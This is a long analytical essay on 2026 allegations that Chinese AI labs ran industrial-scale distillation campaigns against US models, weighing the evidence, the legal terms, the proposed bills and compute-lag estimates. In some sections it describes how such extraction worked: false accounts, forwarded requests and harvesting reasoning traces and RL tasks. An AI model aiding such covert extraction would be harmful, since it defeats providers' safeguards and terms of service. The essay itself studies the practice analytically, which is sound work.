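On 23 April 2026, the White House made the accusation official in a memo, quoted by PC Gamer, that cited "information indicating that foreign entities, principally based in China," were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. China's embassy called this "pure slander". The memo came shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White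 House science adviser who signed the memo, also argued that distilled abilities may not last as providers get better at stopping distillation.

In July the argument moved to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The criticism about evidence was fair, since the detailed reports on Moonshot's activity that summer came later. The innovations don't rule out training on a rival's outputs, because a developer can do that and also improve its architecture. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment from CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

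On 8 September, the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberInsider reports that the agencies also alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

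The advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not be independent of it. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, and five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's September report. The sixth, StepFun, does not, so the agencies probably had at least one other source. The agencies' figure of "millions" is also surprisingly modest, since Anthropic's September counts alone total about 190 million exchanges.

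The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop quotes. Counts of requests can't show this. Showing it would require comparing the value of the copied text with that of the companies' other work, including pretraining and RL. The agencies may have secret intelligence on the companies' plans, but readers of the advisory can't weigh it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in China's AI industry.

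China's commerce ministry responded the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson also said distillation is a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of trying to suppress competitors, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

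These replies don't fit together well. "Groundless" suggests that the companies didn't do what the agencies described, while "common practice" suggests that they may have, but that it was acceptable. In Chen and Li's account, the ministry doesn't discuss any company's records. The article's complaint that the advisory makes serious accusations without published evidence is reasonable. But the ministry has as clear an interest in protecting Chinese companies as Washington has in restraining them.

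On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Two American competitors have now separately accused Moonshot. If each worked from its own records, they are less likely to have both attributed traffic to the wrong company, although they share a commercial interest in the outcome.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

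To show that part of a student model's ability came from a particular teacher, an investigator has to establish that the developer obtained the teacher's outputs, trained on them, and got a better model than it would have got from other text. The available evidence varies in how many of these points it can support.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
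| The developer's own papers and training files | Which outputs went into training, and sometimes the gain | Whatever the developer leaves out | Readers, if the developer publishes enough |
| The provider's account records | Who asked for what, how often and perhaps why | Usually the training, and always the gain | The provider and those it chooses to show |
| Similar wording | Likely exposure to another model's text | How the text got there, and the gain | Anyone who can use both models |
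| A model that calls itself Claude | Possible exposure to Claude's text | Nearly everything else | Anyone who can use the model |

A developer's own papers can provide the strongest evidence. DeepSeek's account of its small student models covers all three facts, as does the paper on *s1* by Muennighoff and colleagues. But a company has little reason to publish these details if it obtained the text by breaking a rival's rules, so a paper that doesn't mention another company's model is very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on one's outputs.

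Account records are the best evidence in the disputed cases because they can identify the customer, and the content of the requests can reveal the customer's purpose. A customer who asks for written-out reasoning on thousands of unrelated problems probably wants training data. Volume alone is less informative, since a developer may send heavy traffic partly to serve its own customers, as Moonshot did when it forwarded requests. Piyush Sharma, the head of a security company, inferred a purpose from volume when he told CyberScoop that with 28.8 million interactions "the goal was clearly replication". The provider holds the records, so outsiders have to trust how it selects and interprets them.

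Similar wording is weaker evidence. Two models can write alike because they learned from the same web pages, because their developers bought examples from the same supplier, or because both were trained on a third model's outputs. Even when one model's text clearly influenced the other, the similarity doesn't show how. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought recorded exchanges from outside suppliers, so its models could resemble Claude even if SenseTime had never sent Claude a request. Conversely, a model trained only on Claude's grades might not sound like Claude.

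The weakest evidence is a model's statement about its own identity, although such statements spread easily as screenshots. R1 once identified itself as OpenAI's work, but it could have learned to do so from web text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of models deliberately trained on Claude's outputs call themselves Claude in some test, as do 15% of models whose training data included such outputs only by accident. If a model calls itself Claude in that test, someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of deliberate training only from 50% to 67%.

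Anthropic's September report weakens this evidence further. If Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes returned Claude's answers to their customers, an answer that identified the model as Claude may have come from Claude. Testers can rule this out by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. The same precaution would make sense for benchmarks, because a score measured through a developer's own service could in principle reflect another model's answers. Anthropic doesn't allege that this happened in any published benchmark.

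### Evidence of a gain

In February, Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of the accused developers "depend in significant part" on American models, but it offered no measurement. Its September report refers to its own distillation research, which found large gains in areas such as coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If that is right, the accused developers had enough text for a substantial gain. But Anthropic doesn't give the size of the improvement or identify the student model, so readers can't convert the finding into a compute multiplier. The finding also doesn't show how well Alibaba or Moonshot used the text they collected, or how much they could have gained by using text from their own models.

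Anthropic's countermeasures may eventually provide better evidence. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that early results showed a 90% to 99% drop in the data distillers could collect. Whitfill recommended looking for events that changed a developer's compute but not the quality of its methods, and the sudden loss of a teacher model could be studied in a similar way. If the accused developers' models then improved more slowly than those of comparable companies, the difference would give some idea of how much the teacher had contributed.

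The comparison would still be rough because developers can keep using text they have already collected or switch to another teacher model, and new models take months to appear. Anthropic also has a reason to publicise safeguards that work. Benchmark scores from before the change are even less useful, since SCSP acknowledges that they can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation. Whether the reported volumes can explain those scores is a separate question.

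### Attack, theft or breach of contract

Much of the dispute is about what to call the practice. Anthropic and the American government use the term "distillation attacks". Lambert, who regards most distillation as routine data processing, objects that this applies the word "attack" to a technique nearly every developer uses, when the complaint is about how certain companies got access. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and reserves "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale copying without permission. That term is clearer, though "illicit" doesn't specify which rule the copying broke.

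Anthropic says the February campaigns violated its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude, which it does not sell in China. A breach of contract is a private matter between a company and its customer, and contracts are hard to enforce against customers abroad. A developer that buys recorded exchanges from a supplier, or finds chatbot answers on public web pages, may also never have agreed to the provider's terms.

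"Theft" is a stronger accusation and is harder to support, because the distiller doesn't take the model's parameters and the original company keeps its model. One could still argue that the outputs reveal a trade secret, or that using false accounts amounts to computer fraud. But the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that wants a new law, considers existing American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets probably inadequate against large, coordinated campaigns. People can reasonably think the conduct is dishonest and still doubt that it is theft under current law.

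No court seems to have tested Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against any of the first three companies when it accused them, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A lawsuit could force both sides to produce records, including the training data that would show what the developers did with Claude's answers.

### The charge of double standards

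Lichtenberg also describes the mockery that greeted Anthropic's complaint. In critics' view, the company was objecting to others training on its model's writing after it had trained on other people's writing without permission. Thousands of authors had accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. It settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Reddit has also accused Anthropic of taking content from its site.

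The comparison is a fair test of Anthropic's principles, but it is irrelevant to whether the accusations are true. The cases also differ, since the authors wanted payment for their own work, while Anthropic wants to stop competitors from reproducing its product's abilities. Either complaint could be seen as deserving more sympathy.

China's commerce ministry made a similar accusation in July, saying that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation, according to Chen and Li. Their article doesn't name any of the companies. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. One of these products is Cursor's Composer 2.5, which starts from Kimi K2.5.

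Cursor started from Kimi's parameters, so it borrowed capability from Kimi, although this isn't distillation. It gained more than it easily could have from Kimi's text, because it received all of Kimi's pretraining. Clear examples of distillation include the student models that Bespoke Labs, an American company, trained on R1's text.

The main difference between American models trained on R1's outputs and Chinese models trained on Claude's is permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows others to train on its outputs, so nobody needed a false account. This is a good answer to the charge that Americans do exactly what they condemn, but it doesn't affect the measurement problem. Both kinds of model have borrowed capability, and estimates of software progress should treat them alike.

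### Bills and sanctions

The main American proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would require the government to assess foreign campaigns against American models and publish a list of those responsible. The government could then impose sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it.

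The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers only some training on other models' outputs. The bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of closed-source models that Americans own, so it does not protect DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish their models' parameters. A June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes training that follows the owner's terms of service as legitimate and fundamentally different from an extraction attack.

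That distinction protects ordinary distillation, but it gives the companies a lot of influence over the law. Each company writes its own terms, so it could turn the same training run from legitimate research into an attack by forbidding a use it previously allowed. The Center for Data Innovation generally supports the bill but objects that its definition is too broad and depends too heavily on terms of service.

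The supporters also have interests other than safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worry that cheaper copies will take their customers, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. Anthropic also favours strict controls on chip exports, and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are because observers credit Chinese developers with innovations they partly copied. This could be true, but Anthropic's support for the controls gives it a political reason, as well as a commercial one, to emphasise the role of copying.

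Congress has also considered milder measures. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from October that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, help companies defend themselves against distillation. One of the bill's sponsors argued that staying ahead is extremely expensive and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

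The US government has so far imposed few direct penalties. As of mid-October, it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A month later, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill and the government to use the Entity List (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). Restrictions on chips are closer to becoming law. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

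## Does distillation explain why followers keep up?

The case for restricting chip sales depends partly on why Chinese developers have progressed so fast. If better ideas let them stay close to the leaders with far fewer chips, the restrictions may achieve little. In its February post, Anthropic answers that copying explains a significant part of the progress. The argument has four steps:

1. Followers trained on the leaders' outputs.
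2. They collected enough text to matter.
3. Without that text, they would have fallen clearly behind.
4. Their progress is therefore no evidence that innovation can make up for scarce chips.

Account records support the first step for several companies, though no outsider has confirmed the records. The newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) argued, after its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, that the companies copying other models were mainly independent ones short of data, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Developers inside large technology companies could instead use data from the parent company's other products. Anthropic's later reports don't fit this well, since they give Alibaba by far the highest count and also list Xiaomi. But Anthropic hasn't accused every Chinese developer, so the distillation argument can't cover Chinese progress as a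 whole.

### How far behind the followers are

Followers keep up in the sense that they stay a few months behind the leading models. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower matching it. They count either Chinese models or open-weight models as followers, and the two groups overlap heavily.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI measures the gap with its capabilities index, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on several benchmarks in April. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, 8 of which keep their questions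 private. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | About 4.4 months |
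| The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models, UK estimate before the K3 tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests, and the same group of models looks almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks. The gap also looks tiny when expressed as a difference in scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a difference of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, but converting that into months requires knowing how fast scores on that measure rise.

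The lag has probably shrunk. The British institute's estimate for the start of 2025 was 6 to 10 months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the lag at 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated at least four months, with a best guess of six. The essay notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. K3 was therefore not a sudden leap that needs its own explanation, though the trend itself could include years of gains from distillation.

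### How much text the followers collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, so estimating the amount of text requires guessing how many tokens each exchange contains. Epoch AI rounds MiniMax's exchanges down to 10 million and assumes 10,000 tokens in each, for a total of 100 billion. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and gets 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The two estimates agree after allowing for the rounding and the extra company, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI took its 10,000 figure from Lambert, who writes Interconnects.

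The table applies three assumptions to the February counts. The row for 1,000 tokens is a deliberately low case.

| Tokens per exchange | MiniMax (13 million exchanges) | Moonshot (3.4 million) | Both | DeepSeek (150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 billion | 3.4 billion | 16 billion | 0.15 billion |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | 34 billion | 164 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 25,000 | 325 billion | 85 billion | 410 billion | 3.8 billion |

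The low case is possible because each request in a long coding session usually resends the whole conversation so far. A count of all the tokens would then include the same text many times, while a student model needs it only once.

Even so, the amounts are large for fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset has 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times that amount very reasonable. DeepSeek used only 4.3 billion tokens to train its small student models. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore had enough text to make a difference, if they trained on much of it.

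Anthropic's September counts would give implausibly large totals on the same assumptions. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base. Either the exchanges were much shorter or Alibaba used many of them for something else, such as engineering work. Volume was hardly the limit by then anyway. Lambert says fine-tuning sets have typically had about a million prompts, and thinks finding good ones is often the hardest part.

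Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its V4 model and suspects that a small team was running an experiment. The small number of exchanges isn't enough to prove this, since a thousand examples transformed the model in *s1*. But that model had not yet learned to reason at length, while DeepSeek already had R1 and its own RL. DeepSeek also used some of the exchanges for grading, or to find inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July could have had a much larger effect, but they can't explain the performance of the version of V4 Pro that CAISI had tested in April.

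### What followers would lose without a teacher

The third step is the hardest to test because it concerns models that nobody trained. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, a July essay in Stratechery, Ben Thompson says that distillation gives Chinese developers a big advantage but doesn't explain all of their success. Thompson thinks the advantage grew as RL became more important, because a developer can use a leading model as the teacher instead of building RL environments, which are practice tasks with a way to grade the results.

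Lambert replied that Chinese developers don't use the strongest models this way during RL, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much. Whether they cost too much depends on the size of the run. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If each had 10,000 tokens, reading all 53 billion tokens would cost a grader's user $265,000 at the $5 per million that Thompson quotes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is close to the $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for training R1-Zero and R1. A developer could have afforded this in 2025, but developers have scaled up RL a great deal since then.

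Lambert's stronger point is that a model generating its own attempts takes most of the compute in RL, and another company's text can't replace those attempts. Millidge considers such text a helpful but optional start for RL and expects Chinese progress to continue without access to American models. Western developers pay human experts through companies such as Scale and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge argues that Chinese developers could hire experts too, but prefer to use models because models are much cheaper.

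Building that substitute would take time. The newsletter Interconnected reports that China has no full-fledged industry for this kind of data, and that one team tried local suppliers but gave up because the data was poor. It expects losing American teacher models to be only a temporary setback, because such an industry is far easier to build than advanced chip factories.

Lambert and Millidge are persuasive about imitation, but Thompson is right that leading models can help with RL. Anthropic says that some distillers wanted Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL. A student model trained on these tasks learns from its own attempts and may never imitate Claude's text, but its developer still avoids much of the work of writing tasks. As RL grows, leading models could therefore matter less to distillers as a source of text to imitate and more as a source of tasks.

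Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whom Thompson quotes, accept that distillation may account for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability, but argue that it accounts for a meaningful share of its advantage over American open-weight models, because American developers have to follow the leaders' terms of service. Both can be true. If a follower is four months behind and would be seven months behind without distillation, then distillation adds little to its total ability but greatly affects its position relative to rivals. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo is 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Amazon has far more money than Moonshot. This fits Meyer and Buhler's argument, but Amazon could be behind for many other reasons.

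The argument also depends on which teachers the followers would lose. Without access to Claude and GPT, a developer could still train on text from open-weight models, which Lambert notes are now very strong. Some of those models may themselves have been trained on Claude's outputs, in which case Anthropic's contribution would remain but be harder to trace.

K3's uneven abilities are only weak evidence of distillation. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest leading models on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder takes this as some support for the accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable. If Fable refuses most cybersecurity requests, a model trained on its outputs would see few examples of such tasks. But Moonshot may have been less interested in hacking skills, or K3 may be weak at long tasks in general.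 Lambert doubts that Fable came out early enough for K3 to be trained on its outputs at all.

### Microsoft's model without an outside teacher

In June 2026, Microsoft described a reasoning model that it had trained without any other company's model as a teacher. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and used another 3.55 trillion in midtraining. It used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources. The model is a mixture of experts with 962 billion parameters, of which it uses 34.7 billion for each token. By the usual formula, training it before RL took

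6 × (3.47 × 10¹⁰) × (3.355 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is less than twice the estimate for R1. The hardware figures are consistent with this. Lockwood lists 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, useful work during 90% of the pretraining run and 51 hours of overhead. If those 51 hours were the other 10%, pretraining lasted about three weeks and the chips ran at a little under a fifth of their full 16-bit speed while working. That is low but believable for this type of network.

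Microsoft then used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. None had been trained on reasoning traces beforehand. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the training questions included more than 5 million on science and mathematics and more than 160,000 on programming. Microsoft distilled the specialists into one model and finished training it with another round of RL.

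The resulting model was competitive with models from a few months earlier. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 95.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) says that it equals Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, with a score of 52.8%. Raters in a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks preferred it to Sonnet 4.6. The DeepLearning.AI summary notes that it was weaker on graduate-level science and agentic programming, and that all the test results came from Microsoft. Opus 4.6 was available by February, so Microsoft was about four months behind on SWE-Bench Pro, at least, which is similar to the lag of the developers accused of copying.

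This is good evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier without imitating a rival's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about developers with few chips, because Microsoft could use thousands of GB200s that Chinese companies can't legally buy, and it could run experiments before the final training run. Microsoft also had years of experience with OpenAI's models. Its earlier Phi models learned from GPT-4 and GPT-5, and another of its models was a fine-tuned version of R1. Knowing what kind of training works is valuable even if none of the old text is used to train the new model.

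The training data may also contain some text from other models. Microsoft took more than 24 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in addition to its own crawl. Millidge is moderately sceptical that the company removed every reasoning trace, since the web is now full of them. Bouchard, in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, points out that the company used self-distillation and synthetic environments during RL, so its claim is narrower than it sounds.

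Above all, Microsoft didn't train a second version with an outside teacher. The company concedes in its technical report that ability gained by imitation is "faster to acquire", but without a second version for comparison, nobody can tell how much time or compute an outside teacher would have saved.

### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, seems to have had the opposite experience. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese report by the journalist Luo Yihang, which traces the company's ban on distillation to April 2023. Some ByteDance engineers had used text from OpenAI's API in research on a small model. The company then introduced checks on the API and banned GPT's text from its training data. It also compared samples of its own models' writing with GPT's, partly to catch annotators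 who had pasted in chatbot answers.

Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI group, have challenged the rule against distillation at least three times since 2025: after DeepSeek released R1, when American developers began to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and, most forcefully, after Kimi K3. They wanted to use leading models' answers to supplement Seed's own training. During the last debate, some suggested using only open-weight models as teachers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected that too, though Seed is still allowed to distil ByteDance's own models. The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports* quotes Zhang as saying that AI development requires "long-termism and delayed gratification".

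By Luo's account, Seed had more money, compute and staff than Moonshot but no language model comparable to K3. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) also reports that smaller rivals have overtaken ByteDance's best models. One would expect this if followers needed a teacher model to keep up. Seed's researchers also expected quick gains from copied text, and their view matters because they know their own training methods.

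However, ByteDance may have made some use of a teacher model. Eight months after the ban supposedly began, The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance* (2023) covered allegations that the company had used OpenAI's technology to build its own model. ByteDance said it had followed the terms of service. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, notes that Anthropic has not accused the company, but iFeng's *张一鸣：字节不会依赖人工智能蒸馏技术* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily check a promise not to distil. The accounts rely on anonymous employees. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) adds that Zhang's reported statement to Seed wasn't a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

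ByteDance and Moonshot differ in more than their choice of training text. ByteDance's flagship language models rarely appear on international leaderboards, so its position is hard to judge. It also built a leading video model during the same period, which must have taken talent and chips. Moonshot may have had better ideas about architecture or RL.

In August 2025, ByteDance released two base versions of its 36-billion-parameter open model Seed-OSS, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. *反蒸馏* (胡说成理, 2026) explains that ByteDance released both because such data might affect later research. Researchers could give both versions the same further training and measure how much of the difference between them remains after RL. That would be much closer to a controlled experiment than comparing ByteDance with Moonshot, although the synthetic data may not have come from a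 stronger model.

### Can distillation make up for a tenfold shortage?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. To compete at the frontier with a tenfold shortage, a follower would have to use its compute ten times as well. Epoch AI's main point is that an improvement narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than it helps those with a lot:

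remaining gap = compute gap × (leader's multiplier / follower's multiplier)

A tenfold gap between the leader and the follower stays tenfold if a new technique gives both a multiplier of 4, but shrinks to 2.5-fold if only the follower gains.

By this standard, inventing better algorithms is not a promising way for followers to catch up. Leaders have more compute for experiments, so they can test more ideas, and some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. They can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. Copying the leaders' methods helps followers, but leaders can copy followers' methods too, especially when followers publish their work.

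Distillation is the best candidate explanation because only followers have a stronger outside model to learn from. But the several-fold saving that Epoch AI considers plausible wouldn't close a tenfold gap, and leading companies also gain by distilling their own unreleased models. If distillation doubles the leader's efficiency and quadruples a follower's, a tenfold gap shrinks only to fivefold.

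However, a tenfold shortage doesn't mean falling further behind every year. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and software progress adds a factor of 6. Their effective compute then grows about 26-fold a year. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute will be as capable as the leaders were

ln(10) / ln(26) ≈ 0.71 years

earlier, or about 8.5 months. This lag stays constant as long as the shortage does. The table also shows what happens if the follower needs three months to adopt each new method, roughly the time Epoch AI allows for a new training run.

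| Follower's situation | Lag if it adopts methods at once | Lag if it takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold shortage | 8.5 months | 10.1 months |
| Fivefold shortage | 5.9 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenfold shortage and a distillation multiplier of 4 | 3.4 months | 5.0 months |

The measured lags give some support to almost every row. The historical average lag of seven months can be explained without distillation if the compute shortage was closer to fivefold. The recent lags of three to four months are harder to explain without it, unless the followers had more compute than people think or the tests overstate their models' abilities. These calculations are rough, and the sixfold rate of software progress may include some gains from copying, but they show that a steady lag is weak evidence of copying. Epoch AI likewise guesses that the capability gap has stayed about the same because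 the compute gap has.

Anthropic's conclusion is too strong even if distillation helped a lot. If distillation made a follower's compute go 4 times as far, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need better methods to make up the remaining factor of 2.5. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. Most of R1's reasoning ability seems to have come from DeepSeek's own RL, so distillation can't easily explain the whole tenfold gap, though knowing that OpenAI had succeeded must have helped.

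The conclusion also doesn't settle whether chip controls work. If followers can replace some chips with copied text, copying is another way around the controls. Anthropic answers that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. That argument is weak for the step of training on copied text, since fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples took only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The pretraining before that step and the RL after it do need a lot of chips, but they would need them without any copying.

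### Other reasons followers keep up

Published methods explain some of the followers' progress. Moonshot says that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. Interconnects traces one of the changes, a way for the network to refer back to earlier text with less computation, to academic work from late 2024. But Moonshot's figure also covers "refined training and data recipes", which could include text from other models. American developers can read the same papers, so published methods help followers keep up but do little to narrow the gap.

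A developer can also reconstruct unpublished methods. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, much of which a small academic team rebuilt within seven months from a rough public description. The copy scored about 80% on a measure where the original scored 90%, and may have used half the compute. Researchers who change jobs carry similar knowledge with them, but they move to leading companies as well as from them, and the best-funded companies can outbid the rest.

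Followers do have some advantages. Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they could spend more of their compute on training. That may be changing, since demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. Followers also avoid repeating many of the leaders' failed experiments. Lambert thinks this makes catching up cheaper, whether or not the follower trains on the leader's outputs.

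Followers may be further behind than their public test scores suggest. Lambert says that Chinese developers look somewhat closer than they are because they approach benchmarks differently. Moonshot reported K3's results at the highest effort setting, where it used far more tokens than the leading models typically use on similar tests. If the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests is correct, a tenfold shortage of compute could explain it without any distillation. But training on a teacher's answers to benchmark-like questions would also produce high scores on public tests, so targeting benchmarks and distillation may overlap.

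Undisclosed compute would change the argument most. iFeng reports that Kratsios, of the White House, claims Moonshot used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from export to China. Lambert has also heard that Chinese developers get meaningful amounts of compute by skirting export controls. If these accounts are true, Anthropic would be right that K3 doesn't prove innovation can replace chips, but only because Moonshot had more chips than outsiders knew.

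## How forecasts change when borrowed capability is counted

Regardless of why the followers are so close to the leaders, their speed is a poor guide to how fast the leaders will advance, because a follower's savings from distillation require a stronger model that already exists.

Published rates indicate how large the error could be. Ho and colleagues estimate software progress among the most capable models at 6× a year, while Scher's median estimate for catch-up is 16× a year. A forecaster who applied the catch-up rate to the most capable models would overestimate their effective compute by a factor of (16/6)², or about 7, after two years. Distillation explains only part of the difference between the two rates, but forecasts of frontier progress should exclude that part.

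### A leader and a follower

As in the earlier calculation of the lag, let the leader's effective compute, L, grow 26-fold a year, including a factor of 6 from software, and give the follower the same methods but a tenth of the compute. On its own, the follower then reaches F = L/10. With a teacher of level T and a distillation multiplier of 4, it reaches

S = max(F, min(4F, T))

So distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by four, up to the teacher's level, and never leaves the follower worse off than it would be without distillation. The table shows the follower's effective compute as a share of the leader's. In the last three columns, distillation starts during the first year.

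| Year | No teacher | Teacher always up to date | Teacher lost after year 1 | First year's growth extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.4 |

During the first year, the follower's software seems to improve 24-fold instead of 6-fold, and its lag falls from 8.5 months to 3.4. Its growth then drops back to the leader's rate and the lag stays at 3.4 months, so extrapolating from the first year would wrongly predict that the follower will be ahead by the end of the second. Shortening the lag further would take a higher multiplier, and even holding it at 3.4 months requires a teacher that improves as fast as the leader.

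If the follower loses access after year 1, it can still learn from text it has already collected. It keeps improving for 3.4 months, until it reaches the level of its last teacher, and then stays at that level for about five months while its own compute and methods catch up. At 8.5 months after losing access, it is where it would have been without any teacher.

A pause by the leader has the same effect, because the teacher stops improving. The follower then catches up after 3.4 months instead of 8.5, but overtaking the leader takes 8.5 months in both cases.

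The hard ceiling is too strict, since a student can pass its teacher through RL. Epoch AI also points out that catching up can make it easier to leap ahead later. If the follower kept a multiplier of 1.5 after losing its teacher, its lag would settle at 7 months instead of 8.5, which is still a one-time gain.

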